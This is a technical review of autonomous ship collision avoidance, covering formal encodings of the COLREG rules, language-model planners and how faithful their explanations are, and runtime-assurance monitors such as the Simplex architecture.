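The judges had nautical advisers, and the parties had agreed on a reconstruction of both ships' tracks, but the courts still disagreed about which rule governed the encounter. A planner that followed the Court of Appeal's 2018 reading would have become wrong in February 2021 without any change to its code. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the Supreme Court's ruling to become the leading authority and to be influential outside England, but foreign courts may still read the rules differently. An auditor therefore needs to know which reading a rule set follows, and as of what date.

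Briggs and Hamblen also show how far a rule's legal meaning can be from its literal one. They quote a 1928 judgment on the duty to keep course and speed: "You keep your speed although you stop to pick up a pilot." The stand-on ship may continue its current manoeuvre, even if that means turning or slowing, provided those on the other ship can reasonably tell what it is doing. A program that compares speeds a minute apart would record this as a breach. The judges are strict about rule 2, however. A ship may depart from the rules only as far as necessary to avoid immediate danger, and an appeal to good seamanship is no substitute for following them.

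### A rule tree that records its reasoning

*Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, an OCEANS 2025 conference paper by Verma, Varghese and colleagues, builds rulings like this one into a nine-tier decision tree. The program checks for immediate danger (rule 2), then for ships with special status, such as fishing vessels (rule 18), then for poor visibility (rule 19) and narrow channels (rule 9). It classifies the encounter under rules 13 to 17 only after these checks. The remaining tiers resolve clashes between rules, check that the action is safe, choose the sound signals and log the path through the tree. When two rules clash, the more specific one usually prevails, a principle lawyers call *lex specialis*.

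The rules are short logical statements in the style of the programming language Prolog. They divide the horizon into 32 sectors of 11.25° each, with sector 0 straight ahead. In the worked encounter, the other ship is in sector 4 as seen from own ship, and own ship is in sector 28 as seen from the other. The proof runs as follows:

1. There is a risk of collision. (The program receives this as a fact.)
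2. Own ship is not overtaking, because it would have to be in sectors 10 to 22 as seen from the other ship.
3. The ships are not head-on, because each would have to be in the other's sector 0.
4. They are therefore crossing.
5. The other ship is in sectors 1 to 15, which is own ship's starboard side, so own ship gives way.

An auditor can check each line separately. Verma and colleagues expect this to give regulators an objective test, because a ship either produces a proof in the correct legal order or does not.

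They work through three scenarios. In the first, own ship's draught confines it to a narrow channel while a ferry crosses from starboard. Rule 15 alone would make own ship give way, but the tree ranks its special status higher, so own ship holds its course and the ferry passes astern. In the second, own ship must keep clear of a tanker to starboard and a fishing vessel to port, with shallow water limiting any turn to starboard. It slows down substantially and turns slightly to starboard. In the third, own ship is overtaking in a channel when another ship approaches from starboard but is not yet on its final approach. Following the Ever Smart ruling, the tree keeps the crossing rules in force, so own ship stops overtaking and slows down.

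All three answers look sensible, but the evidence is limited. The printed rules establish duties and priorities, but the choice of manoeuvre appears to come from the accompanying written argument. Verma and colleagues cover only some of the regulations and leave simulation and sea trials to later work.

### Checking a learned planner over time

Compliance depends on both a ship's duty at a given moment and what the ship does over the next several minutes to fulfil it. Other researchers express this with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) requires a ship that detects a give-way encounter to carry out a compliant manoeuvre until a collision is no longer possible. An emergency rule applies if the other ship fails to act.

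Krasowski and Althoff use these rules to constrain a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The rules apply to what the planner does, so nobody has to understand its weights. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted version of the rules to search for encounters in which a learned planner breaks them. This helps testers, who would otherwise have to guess where the planner is weak.

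Both uses require a number for "early". Müller and colleagues give the ship a time *t* to carry out the manoeuvre and 2*t* to remove the risk of collision. If *t* were three minutes, a turn finished after 2 minutes 59 seconds would pass and one finished after 3 minutes 1 second would fail, though a mariner would see no difference. Temporal logic can soften this cutoff because it can also score how narrowly a track passes or fails.

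### Ranking duties when a ship cannot fulfil them all

COLREG assigns most duties between pairs of ships, so a third ship can make full compliance impossible. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) handle this with a partial order, a ranking that may leave some items unranked against each other. They rank avoiding a collision above both giving way and standing on, but leave those two unranked against each other because they believe COLREG does not establish which matters more.

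For each duty towards each other ship, a track scores zero if it fulfils the duty and below zero if it doesn't, with worse breaches scoring lower. One track is at least as good as another if, for every duty on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked duty. Under this partial order, no amount of improvement on minor points can outweigh a worse collision, as it can in the many planners that add up weighted scores.

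In one simulation, three ships converge in a triangle, and each must give way to one ship and stand on for another. All three turn to starboard, which breaks their duty to stand on. Lercher and colleagues audit each breach by trying the breaching ship's other possible tracks while keeping the other ships' tracks unchanged. A breach is "forced" if the ship could have reduced it only by doing worse on another duty that ranks higher or has no set ranking relative to the breached one. In the triangle, each ship had two tracks that would have fulfilled its stand-on duty, but both would have worsened its give-way score. Across seven encounters with two to four ships, no ships collided and every breach was forced.

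The researchers also programmed one ship in each of four runs to head straight for its goal regardless of the rules. The audit identified three of these four ships. The fourth was the stand-on ship in relation to both other ships in its run, so going straight was legal.

An outcome is permitted if no ship could comply better by changing only its own track. The most useful result for a regulator is a theorem that adding a rank can remove permitted outcomes but cannot create new ones. When Lercher and colleagues added rule 18's ranking of vessel types to a triangle that included a fishing vessel, the number of permitted outcomes fell from 92 to 50. A manufacturer can likewise add its own aims, such as a short route, below the legal duties without making an illegal outcome acceptable.

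Calling a breach "forced" means only that none of the listed tracks would have avoided it. Each ship in the triangle had 41 tracks to choose from, and another track might have avoided the breach. The ships also exchange proposals and commit to complete tracks before the encounter begins, but COLREG applies equally to a dinghy with an outboard motor, which will not take part in such an exchange.

The Supreme Court's judgment might also support ranking the give-way and stand-on duties, which Lercher and colleagues leave unranked. Briggs and Hamblen call the give-way duty almost unqualified and the stand-on duty qualified, and say a stand-on ship may have to take account of a third ship it must avoid. On that reading, the three ships in the triangle may not have broken rule 17, although the audit records a breach for each.

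### The objection that code fixes one reading

Courts and mariners interpret the collision regulations in context, whereas a formal rule set commits a ship to one interpretation in advance. Two published encodings treat a fairly ordinary encounter differently. Suppose another ship is two miles away, 8° to the left of own ship's bow, on the opposite course. The ships would pass about 0.28 miles apart, close enough for a cautious system to assume a risk of collision.

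*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) treats anything within 10° of the bow as ahead, so it would class this encounter as head-on and both ships would turn to starboard. In the rules that Verma and colleagues print, only sector 0 is ahead, and 8° to port falls in sector 31. The encounter then becomes a crossing in which each ship has the other on its port side, so both would stand on instead of giving way.

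The usual reply is that people can contest a published reading. Anyone with the paper can find that flaw by working through a few lines. The same page has two smaller slips. The exception based on Ever Smart looks for channel information under the label "status", but the program stores it under "waterway", so the exception would never take effect. The clause for fishing vessels misspells "status" as "staus", so as printed it would not give the fishing vessel in the second scenario its priority. These misprints may be only in the paper and not in the working program, but a certifier would want to check.

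Lawyers could also dispute the legal interpretation. Verma and colleagues cite Ever Smart for the claim that a ship constrained by its draught has priority over an ordinary one, but the court answered two questions, about narrow channels and steady courses, and neither concerned draught. Their exception based on Ever Smart also makes a ship entering a channel give way to one already inside, even where the crossing rules would have made the entering ship stand on. The court held that the narrow-channel rule replaces the crossing rules for a ship on its final approach, not that the crossing rules are reversed.

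A neural network trained on recorded voyages also learns a reading of COLREG from the habits of the officers who sailed them, but no line in it states that reading for a lawyer to dispute. The reply is therefore fairly convincing as a comparison between the two techniques, but weaker as a defence of any particular rule set, because someone must have the authority to settle the dispute and get the code changed. Since each Administration agrees its own criteria, two ships in the same encounter could follow different approved readings. Briggs and Hamblen stress that the rules need a uniform interpretation that mariners of every nationality can apply. One public rule set, tested against decided cases, would come closer to that. The agreed tracks of Ever Smart and Alexandra 1 would make a good first test, which a rule set would pass if it required Alexandra 1 to keep clear.

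### What a log of rules can prove

A log entry such as "rule 15, give way, turn 30° to starboard" is evidence only that the planner obeyed the rules it was given. A certifier also needs legal and nautical review and test cases to check that the programmers encoded the rules correctly, and evidence from the sensors to check that the planner's picture of the traffic was right.

Suppose the sensors in the worked encounter measure the other ship's speed as 10 knots instead of 12. The predicted CPA becomes 0.36 miles. A planner that ignores ships passing more than 0.3 miles away would log "no risk of collision" and hold its course. Every step in its proof would be valid, but the ships would collide if the error persisted and the other ship did not act.

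Verma and colleagues assume perfect sensors, and their program does not calculate the risk of collision. In their first scenario, the ships are supposed to be on a steady bearing. But starting two miles apart at the stated courses and speeds (8 knots for own ship and 10 for the ferry), they would miss each other by about 0.22 miles. The bearing would change slowly, and the program cannot detect the discrepancy.

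Dietrich and colleagues show that software applying the same rules can perform very differently depending on how it handles uncertainty. They ran a model tugboat towards a model drillship in a laboratory pool, in still water and in waves, while software checked for head-on and crossing encounters. One version predicted a single track for the drillship. It detected half of the six head-on encounters in still water, and three of the eight in waves ended in a collision. The other version calculated the range of positions the drillship might reach in the next 2.5 seconds and reacted if any of them would create an encounter. It detected all 16 head-on and all 24 crossing encounters, with no collisions. There were few trials, and a motion-capture system gave both versions almost perfect position data, which no ship has at sea.

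Patil and colleagues similarly enlarge the set of velocities their planner avoids, to allow for errors in the other ship's position and speed. This margin protects against errors up to the size the designer assumed, but it doesn't help when the sensors miss a ship or confuse it with another.

Both ships at Jebel Ali had problems of this kind. Alexandra 1's position transmitter was not working, and Ever Smart's automatic radar plotting was following the pilot launch instead of the tanker. A planner relying on that plot could have applied every rule correctly to the wrong vessel. The courts could establish what had happened because both ships carried voyage data recorders. After a collision involving an autonomous ship, investigators would need the raw radar and camera data as well as the planner's log.

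## Language models that apply the collision regulations

To encode COLREG in logic, programmers have to define every vague phrase, such as "ample time", in advance. A language model seems to avoid that work, because a developer can describe the rules in ordinary English and let the model interpret such phrases in each encounter. Since 2024, several groups have connected language models to simulated ships, which mostly avoided collisions. The models can also write a reason for each decision. These reasons resemble the log an auditor wants, but they are poor evidence of how the models reached their decisions.

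### From traffic data to a change of course

*COLREG 3* (2024), a Swedish pre-study, considered ChatGPT and GPT-4 as aids for resolving complex traffic situations. It used fixed scenes rather than a moving ship, and the results were poor. In *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs* (2024), Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem let GPT-4 choose the manoeuvres of a simulated vessel travelling at 32 knots. GPT-4 took the expected action in four encounters, each with one other ship.

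GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the design has lasted. Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem (2026), in *CORALL*, replaced it with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that OpenAI hosts, and added encounters with up to three other ships. Once a second, the system works through these steps:

1. Conventional software calculates the range, relative bearing, CPA and TCPA of each ship.
2. It combines range, CPA and TCPA into a risk score between 0 and 1.
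3. It writes these numbers into a prompt, along with instructions on COLREG and a short history of the encounter, which discourages the model from changing its mind every second.
4. The model returns up to 50 fragments of text in a fixed format: a rule number, an action and an explanation. The action is to turn to starboard, turn to port or stand on.
5. A program converts the action into a number, *K*, which is +1 for starboard, −1 for port and 0 for standing on.
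6. A conventional controller multiplies *K* by weights for the other ship's range and bearing, adds the result to the heading that the route requires, and adjusts the steering 100 times a second.

The model therefore sets only the direction of a turn, and the controller sets its size. The range weight is 1 when the other ship is within 0.1 nautical miles and falls to 0 at 0.5 miles, so an order to turn has no effect beyond that distance. In the head-on test, the ships close at a combined 35 knots and cover the last half-mile in 51 seconds. In the crossing example in the previous section, own ship turned at four miles.

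The system could therefore cite the duty to act early, choose the correct direction and still act late. A certifier who tested only the model's answers would miss this problem, because it lies in the controller. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the system's manoeuvres with the judgement of expert mariners.

### How often the models are right

CORALL avoided collisions in all 22 Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters with one to three other ships. The simulation assumed ideal sensor data and predictable traffic. Agyei and colleagues judged compliance with the collision regulations from the ship's behaviour and did not formally verify it.

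Individual decisions were less reliable. The researchers measured the share of correct decisions in two of the encounters, both for the full system and for versions with parts removed or changed. The full system scored 96.7 percent in a head-on encounter with one ship and 85.0 percent in an encounter with three. All the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 decisions, which would mean the full system made two errors in the first encounter and nine in the second.

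The ship could tolerate those errors because it responds slowly and the model runs again every second. This protects against scattered mistakes but would not help if the model misread an encounter in the same way for a minute.

*Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two open models instead. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 runs the process and calls conventional programs for sensor data and the closest point of approach (CPA). A 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on 150,000 three-ship scenarios with decisions checked by experienced captains, recommends a manoeuvre, which the larger model then reviews. The system avoided collisions in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, but in one head-on run the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles (about 296 metres) apart, less than the length of the simulated tanker (304.8 metres).

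The researchers also compared their system with GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When these models had to calculate CPA themselves, they kept manoeuvring to avoid a collision after the danger had passed. When the conventional programs supplied the figures, both steered sensibly but still occasionally made things up. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning treated a ship as being to starboard when the prompt had placed it to port. Under the crossing rule, that mistake can lead a ship to give way when it should hold its course. DeepSeek also took 58 seconds per decision on average, against 15 for the specially trained model. Either delay would use much of the time available in a close encounter, although faster hardware will shorten both.

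In *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, Silwal and Dubey (2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude on five encounters with several vessels. They described each encounter at three levels of detail and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 450 runs. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, but all three models made decisions that were inconsistent with COLREGs. A low collision rate therefore doesn't prove compliance, because a ship can break the rules without hitting another vessel, particularly when the other ships in the simulation never react to it.

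Models that work directly from video have a harder task. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterVideoQA*, collected 3,029 clips from rivers, harbours and open sea and wrote 3,673 questions about them. Some questions ask what is visible, and others ask what the vessel should do. Their own system retrieves passages from maritime regulations, drafts an answer, and has another model grade the draft before releasing it. Its best version scored 0.602 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answers, as graded by a GPT model. In the breakdown by type of question, that version scored 0.549 on perception but only 0.434 on action, and took about 20 seconds per answer. (All five scores in the breakdown are below 0.602, so the overall figure cannot be their average.)

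These scores measure similarity to a reference answer, not the share of decisions that were safe. The ranking is still informative because it shows that the questions about what to do were the hardest. Guan and colleagues also report that conflicts among several vessels remain difficult even when the system has the text of COLREG.

Current models are much more capable than any of these and would probably confuse port and starboard less often. But better scores would not show whether an auditor can rely on a model's explanations.

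### Can a written reason serve as an audit trail?

An explanation can fail an audit because it is wrong or because it had little to do with the decision. The first fault is easier to find. In the head-on encounter illustrated in the CORALL paper, the recorded time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is −9.24 seconds, meaning the ships had passed their closest point nine seconds earlier, yet the explanation calls for "immediate action". The cause is probably the conventional software. Its published algorithm ignores the sign of TCPA, so a ship that has just passed gets the same score as one about to reach its closest point. The language model then wrote a convincing explanation based on the high score.

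The scores themselves also fail a simple check. The risk score is the average of three terms, each between 0 and 1:

risk = (*f*(CPA) + *f*(TCPA) + *f*(range)) / 3

With the published settings, the range term is 0 for any ship more than 0.3 miles away, so its score cannot exceed 2/3, or about 0.67. But two published log entries show scores of 0.71 at 0.33 miles and 0.69 at 0.47 miles. The program may have used different settings from those in the paper, but the log does not record the settings, so an auditor couldn't tell from it.

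The 2024 system has a similar entry. GPT-4 described the risk in a crossing as "manageable" and kept its course. The encounter had breached three of Agyei and colleagues' four danger thresholds: the risk score was 0.78 against a limit of 0.75, the TCPA 53 seconds against 60, and the range 407 metres against 1,000. Only the CPA, at 296 metres, was above its limit of 250. Standing on may have been correct, but the explanation obscures how close the decision was.

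#### Faithfulness

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the output. A reason can be correct without being faithful. For example, an officer might turn to starboard out of habit and afterwards cite rule 15, which requires that turn. The citation would be correct, but it would not help anyone predict what the officer will do when habit and rule 15 conflict.

CORALL's output format gives a reason to doubt the model's explanations. The model writes the rule number first, then the action, then the explanation. Because a language model generates text in order, the explanation cannot have caused the action and at best describes a computation that had already finished. The rule number could have influenced the choice of action.

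The developers' own experiment gives further reason to doubt that the explanations reflect how the model decides. The explanations often cite the risk score, but when Agyei and colleagues removed CPA, TCPA or range from the score, accuracy stayed at 96.7 percent in the head-on encounter and fell only from 85 to 80 percent in the three-ship encounter. They infer that the model can compensate by using other geometric information in the prompt. If so, an explanation such as "moderate risk (0.65)" may cite a number that had little effect on the decision. However, the experiment measured average accuracy and did not track how individual decisions and their explanations changed together, so it did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

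An experimenter could test whether the explanations are faithful by rerunning an encounter with only the risk score changed. If the action never changed but the explanations kept citing the score, they would be unfaithful. The experimenter could also add something irrelevant, such as a remark that the owner prefers port turns. If the model then turned to port more often but still cited only COLREG, its explanations would omit a real cause.

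Asking the model to reason before it answers, as Navigation-GPT does, at least allows the reasoning to affect the decision. It can also help engineers find errors. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it had confused port and starboard, which a command alone would not have revealed. But a model can still write sound reasoning and base its decision on something else, so the same tests are necessary.

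#### A logged reason and a logged proof

Deleting CORALL's explanation would not change that second's action, but the decision of Verma and colleagues' rule tree depends on the text it produces. For example, without the line establishing that the ships are crossing, the duty to give way no longer follows.

English instructions are less predictable than a badly encoded rule, which has the same effect every time. The 2024 paper's guide to angles classes everything between 6° and 112° as overtaking. The crossing in the previous section would therefore count as overtaking whether the angle is the other ship's bearing (45°) or the difference between the courses (90°). GPT-4 might have followed the mistaken guide or relied on what it had learned about COLREG in training, and it is impossible to tell which from the prompt.

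A program can check any ship's recorded track against temporal-logic rules, such as those in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, whether a person or a machine steered the ship. A language-model system could therefore log its inputs and actions while a separate checker recorded whether the ship had kept the rules. An auditor could use this record to establish compliance in the encounters that occurred, and it would be much better evidence than the model's own account. It would not explain the model's choices or show what the model will do in the next encounter.

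### Running the same encounter again

Investigators may also want to replay a decision, and testers need to know whether a good run will repeat. Agyei and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which they say ensures deterministic decisions, but this setting only reduces randomness. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power. If the model gives "starboard" a probability of 55 percent and "stand on" 45 percent, the ratio is 1.22 and its tenth power is about 7.4. The system would then choose "stand on" roughly 12 percent of the time, or about seven times a minute at one call per second. If the probabilities were 90 and 10 percent, it would almost never choose the less likely action. The remaining randomness matters most in close decisions, which are also the most likely to be disputed.

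Setting the temperature to zero and using the modified software from Thinking Machines Lab would make the model's output repeatable, which is useful in an investigation. But testers would then learn no more from running an identical prompt a hundred times than from running it once, so they would have to vary the encounter or its wording.

The wording of a prompt affects the model's answers. In CORALL's experiment, a shorter set of instructions reduced accuracy from 96.7 to 88.3 percent in the head-on encounter and from 85 to 80 percent in the three-ship one. Silwal and Dubey also found that DeepSeek was sensitive to how clear the prompt was. On a ship, a program would supply most of the wording and could keep it fixed, but the wording of radio messages and operators' remarks would vary.

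Testers can use some variations without agreeing on the correct action. Rotating a whole open-water encounter by 90° changes every compass heading but no ship's duties, so the action should stay the same. It should also stay the same if testers list the ships in another order or change their names, which appear in some of Navigation-GPT's training examples. Mirroring a simple crossing, however, should swap the give-way and stand-on duties, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions fails. This tests directly for the error DeepSeek made.

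Updating the model is a larger change. Ma and colleagues tested three different models in the same framework with the same supporting programs. All three could steer around the traffic, but GPT-4o manoeuvred more aggressively, and DeepSeek's answers varied in structure and often departed from navigational terms. So an owner who replaces the model cannot assume that earlier test results still hold, even if the new one is better on average. CORALL's developers also stored corrections in the model's memory during development. These affect its answers, so changing them would also require new tests.

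### What a certifier could require

Most of the useful conditions concern the software around the model. The table shows what each would achieve and which problem would remain.

| Condition | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's weights, instructions and stored corrections on the ship, unchanged since the tests | Silent updates and loss of connection | The model may repeat the same mistake every time |
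| Fix the temperature at zero and use repeatable arithmetic | Different answers to identical prompts | Different answers to reworded prompts |
| Permit only a short list of actions | Invented or unreadable commands | A wrong choice from the list |
| Calculate range, bearing and CPA in conventional software | The model's arithmetic errors | Errors in that software or in the sensors |
| Set a deadline and a default action | Waiting for a late answer | The default may not suit the encounter |
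| Repeat tests with reworded, rotated and mirrored encounters | Passing because of one convenient wording | Situations that nobody thought to vary |

CORALL meets some of these conditions. It has a list of three actions and calculates the geometry separately. But its language model runs on OpenAI's servers. In the test with a small onboard computer, that computer ran only the rest of the system. Answers took 0.64 seconds on average, with occasional delays of more than a second. The developers attribute these delays to the network and the servers, and expect a model on board to respond faster. At sea, the connection would usually depend on a satellite link.

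The prompt can state the list of actions, and software can also enforce it. Before the model chooses each fragment of text, the software can set the probability of every fragment outside the permitted format to zero. The model then cannot issue a command that is not on the list, though it may still choose the wrong one. A runtime monitor could block some of these errors.

CORALL's list is probably too short, because it does not include slowing down. Adding speed changes would make the system more useful but would also give testers more combinations to examine. Certifiers prefer a short list, but a longer one gives the model more ways to handle unusual situations, which is the main argument for using a language model.

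### Advice or decision

Ma and colleagues built Navigation-GPT for situations no programmer foresaw. They accept that conventional programs could handle their ordinary head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, perhaps more efficiently. In one test, the system's smaller model recommended the turn to starboard that COLREG would normally require. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt about a large area of fishing nets to starboard, the larger model rejected the turn and recommended slowing down or stopping, although nobody had written a rule for nets. In another test, with nets ahead and to starboard, it recommended turning to port.

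Both answers were sensible, but they are single demonstrations, and somebody had already done the hard part by describing the nets in words. Slowing down is also a standard way to avoid a collision, and Verma and colleagues' rule tree does much the same when shallow water limits a turn to starboard. A programmer's rule for a lack of room to starboard would have covered the nets even if the programmer had never thought of them, whereas the language model inferred from the description that the nets meant a lack of room.

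Agreements made by radio are a better example of something that rules handle badly. *MARQA*, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, notes that ships may agree on a manoeuvre by radio when following COLREG strictly is impractical. An autonomous ship needs a way to take part in such agreements, and a language model is well suited to interpreting what the other officer proposes. People's record also weakens the case for leaving everything to them. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor.

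The case for limiting language models to advice is that they add new errors to encounters that simpler software can already handle, and that people can't inspect a model's reasons the way they can inspect a rule. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) takes the same position on the maritime rules for hazardous cargo. It concludes that no current model is fit to make compliance decisions unaided, and recommends keeping trained people in charge and retesting as models change.

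Cargo planners can usually check advice before loading begins, but an officer in a close encounter may have less than a minute. The officer must also weigh a safe passing distance against unnecessary changes of course and speed, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes as a complex mental calculation. Zhang and colleagues add that a remote operator may be supervising several ships over a delayed or poor connection. Someone in that position may accept a fluent recommendation because there is no time to check it, so the advice in effect becomes the decision. A certifier should therefore test the officer and the model together, include some wrong recommendations, and count how many the officer rejects in time.

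The fishing-net example suggests a narrower job for the language model that keeps most of the benefit. The model could translate a radio message or a lookout's report into a fact, such as "no room to starboard", and a conventional planner would use that fact to choose the manoeuvre. The log would contain the original words, the translation and the rule applied, so a person could check the translation against the original without knowing the model's weights. Mistranslations would still be dangerous. A false report of nets could rule out the only safe turn, and a misunderstood radio agreement could send both ships the same way. The planner would need to treat the model's output as one more fallible sensor, and never let it remove a ship that the radar detects.

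## Putting a trusted monitor around an untrusted component

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks only what a component does during operation and can block or replace its output. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and air forces already apply it to human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

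### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows a design called Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to work by Seto in 1998 and Sha in 2001. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module, also verified, switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

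The module has to switch before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set *R* of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

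Let *x* be the current state, *u* the command that the advanced controller proposes, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) the state at the next check, where *w* is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The module accepts *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R* for every disturbance the designers allow for. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over while *x* is still in *R*.

### The latest moment to switch at 12 knots

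Suppose a cargo ship is heading for an anchored barge at 12 knots, or 6.17 metres per second, and its fallback is to stop completely. The figures below are assumptions, whereas a real applicant would measure the delays and take the stopping distance from sea trials.

| Item | Assumption | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 seconds to confirm the barge's position | 62 m |
| Decision | 5 seconds | 31 m |
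| Handover | 15 seconds until the engine responds | 93 m |
| Stopping | Full astern from 12 knots | 1,200 m |
| Clearance | Gap to leave in front of the barge | 150 m |
| Wait for the next check | 10 seconds | 62 m |

The first five items add up to about 1,540 metres, the shortest range from which the ship can still recover. If the monitor let the ship carry on at 1,550 metres, the next check would come too late. The monitor therefore has to switch at the first check that shows a range of less than about 1,600 metres (0.86 nautical miles), more than four minutes before the ship would reach the barge.

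The sensors must also detect the barge at that range. If they reliably detect such objects only within 1,000 metres, no switching rule can make 12 knots safe with this fallback. Assuming stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the ship would have to slow to about 8.9 knots.

If the fallback is instead a 30° turn to starboard, the monitor has to switch at a range of about 2.1 miles in the crossing encounter worked through earlier, where both ships were making 12 knots and own ship had to give way. The turn gives a passing distance of about 0.26 times the range at which the ship turns, so passing half a mile away requires a turn at 1.93 miles. The ships close at 17 knots, so the 40 seconds of delays add 0.19 miles.

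### Black-box Simplex

Classic Simplex requires a proof that the baseline controller is safe, which is hard to obtain for a ship in traffic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by having the decision module check a complete escape plan at every step. Neither controller needs a proof, and the module doesn't use the internals of either. On a ship it would work like this:

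1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "hold course for ten seconds".
2. The baseline controller adds an escape, such as "then turn 30° to starboard and steady".
3. The module simulates the whole sequence. If the ship stays safe throughout and can continue the last command indefinitely, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the rest of the sequence it stored last time.

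The module always holds a plan that has already passed, so the ship stays safe even if both controllers fail at once. The proof assumes that the initial plan is safe, the module is correct, and the model of the ship and its surroundings is accurate.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The baseline controller used neural networks meant for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, which enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft crossing the same circle stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

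However, the module in these tests checked planned paths for all the aircraft together. A ship's monitor does not control the surrounding traffic, so it would have to allow for everything another ship might plausibly do. Fewer plans will pass as it allows for more possibilities.

### What certification gains

Aviation has a standard for this pattern, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. The designer has to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it can both detect misbehaviour and recover from it:

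coverage = (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

Each *F* is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle, and each *M* is the set in which one monitor works. Designers must keep the system within the conditions that its monitors and recovery functions cover. They must also quantify every delay from sensor input to completed recovery, as in the ship example. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers must fill any gap in coverage with another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there.

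The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the function requires. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback need the strictest level, but the neural network that normally steers does not. Certifiers can then apply ordinary methods, such as tracing code to requirements, to the parts those methods suit.

This also makes updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when the advanced controller changes, and ASTM lists upgrades after certification among the benefits. For a ship, the safety argument could still hold after the planner is retrained, or even after a supplier changes a language model without notice.

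Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when that promise holds. The untrusted component must have no route to the controls except through the monitor, and the monitor must limit the chance that its list of permitted actions includes an unsafe one. The probability of an accident is then at most the sum of those chances over all checks, plus the risk that the fallback's proof is wrong. With a check every ten seconds, a chance of one in 100 million per check adds up to about 3 percent a year.

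A monitor does not make a bad planner acceptable. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design. A planner that often triggers the fallback exposes the ship to the fallback's risks more often. A monitor that checks only distances also does not prove compliance with COLREG.

### The monitor's own perception

The 1,600-metre rule works only if the monitor has the barge's position. If that position comes from the same neural network that the planner uses, one missed detection causes both the monitor and the planner to fail.

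Checking the network's confidence helps only partly. *GURU* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. A second copy of the network would share its faults. The nuclear industry's established defence against such shared failures is to use different designs.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a predecessor of its system, a monitor for self-driving cars that detects obstacles from laser measurements with a conventional algorithm instead of learned perception. The predecessor's developers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. A certifier can use this condition as an exact statement of what the monitor can detect.

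It also shows which objects the monitor may miss. With invented values of *k* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.5 metres, the guarantee at 1,600 metres would cover only objects at least 3.7 metres high, which might include a barge but not a kayak. The car result does not transfer directly to a ship, because waves can hide low objects and the ship rolls. A similar condition for marine radar would still be more useful to a certifier than an average accuracy score, because it would identify the boats that need another safeguard.

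Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use some learned outputs, such as the position of lane markings, although safety standards normally prohibit this. They analyse how faults pass between functions and treat two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, directly or indirectly. This rules out errors passed from one to the other through the software, but low sun could still blind two camera networks at once even if they never exchange data.

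### False alarms and lost performance

A monitor that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, it would stop the ship without cause almost nine times a day. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about one false stop every four months if the errors were independent, but a patch of radar clutter can easily last for two checks. The ship also travels another 62 metres while the monitor waits for the second alarm.

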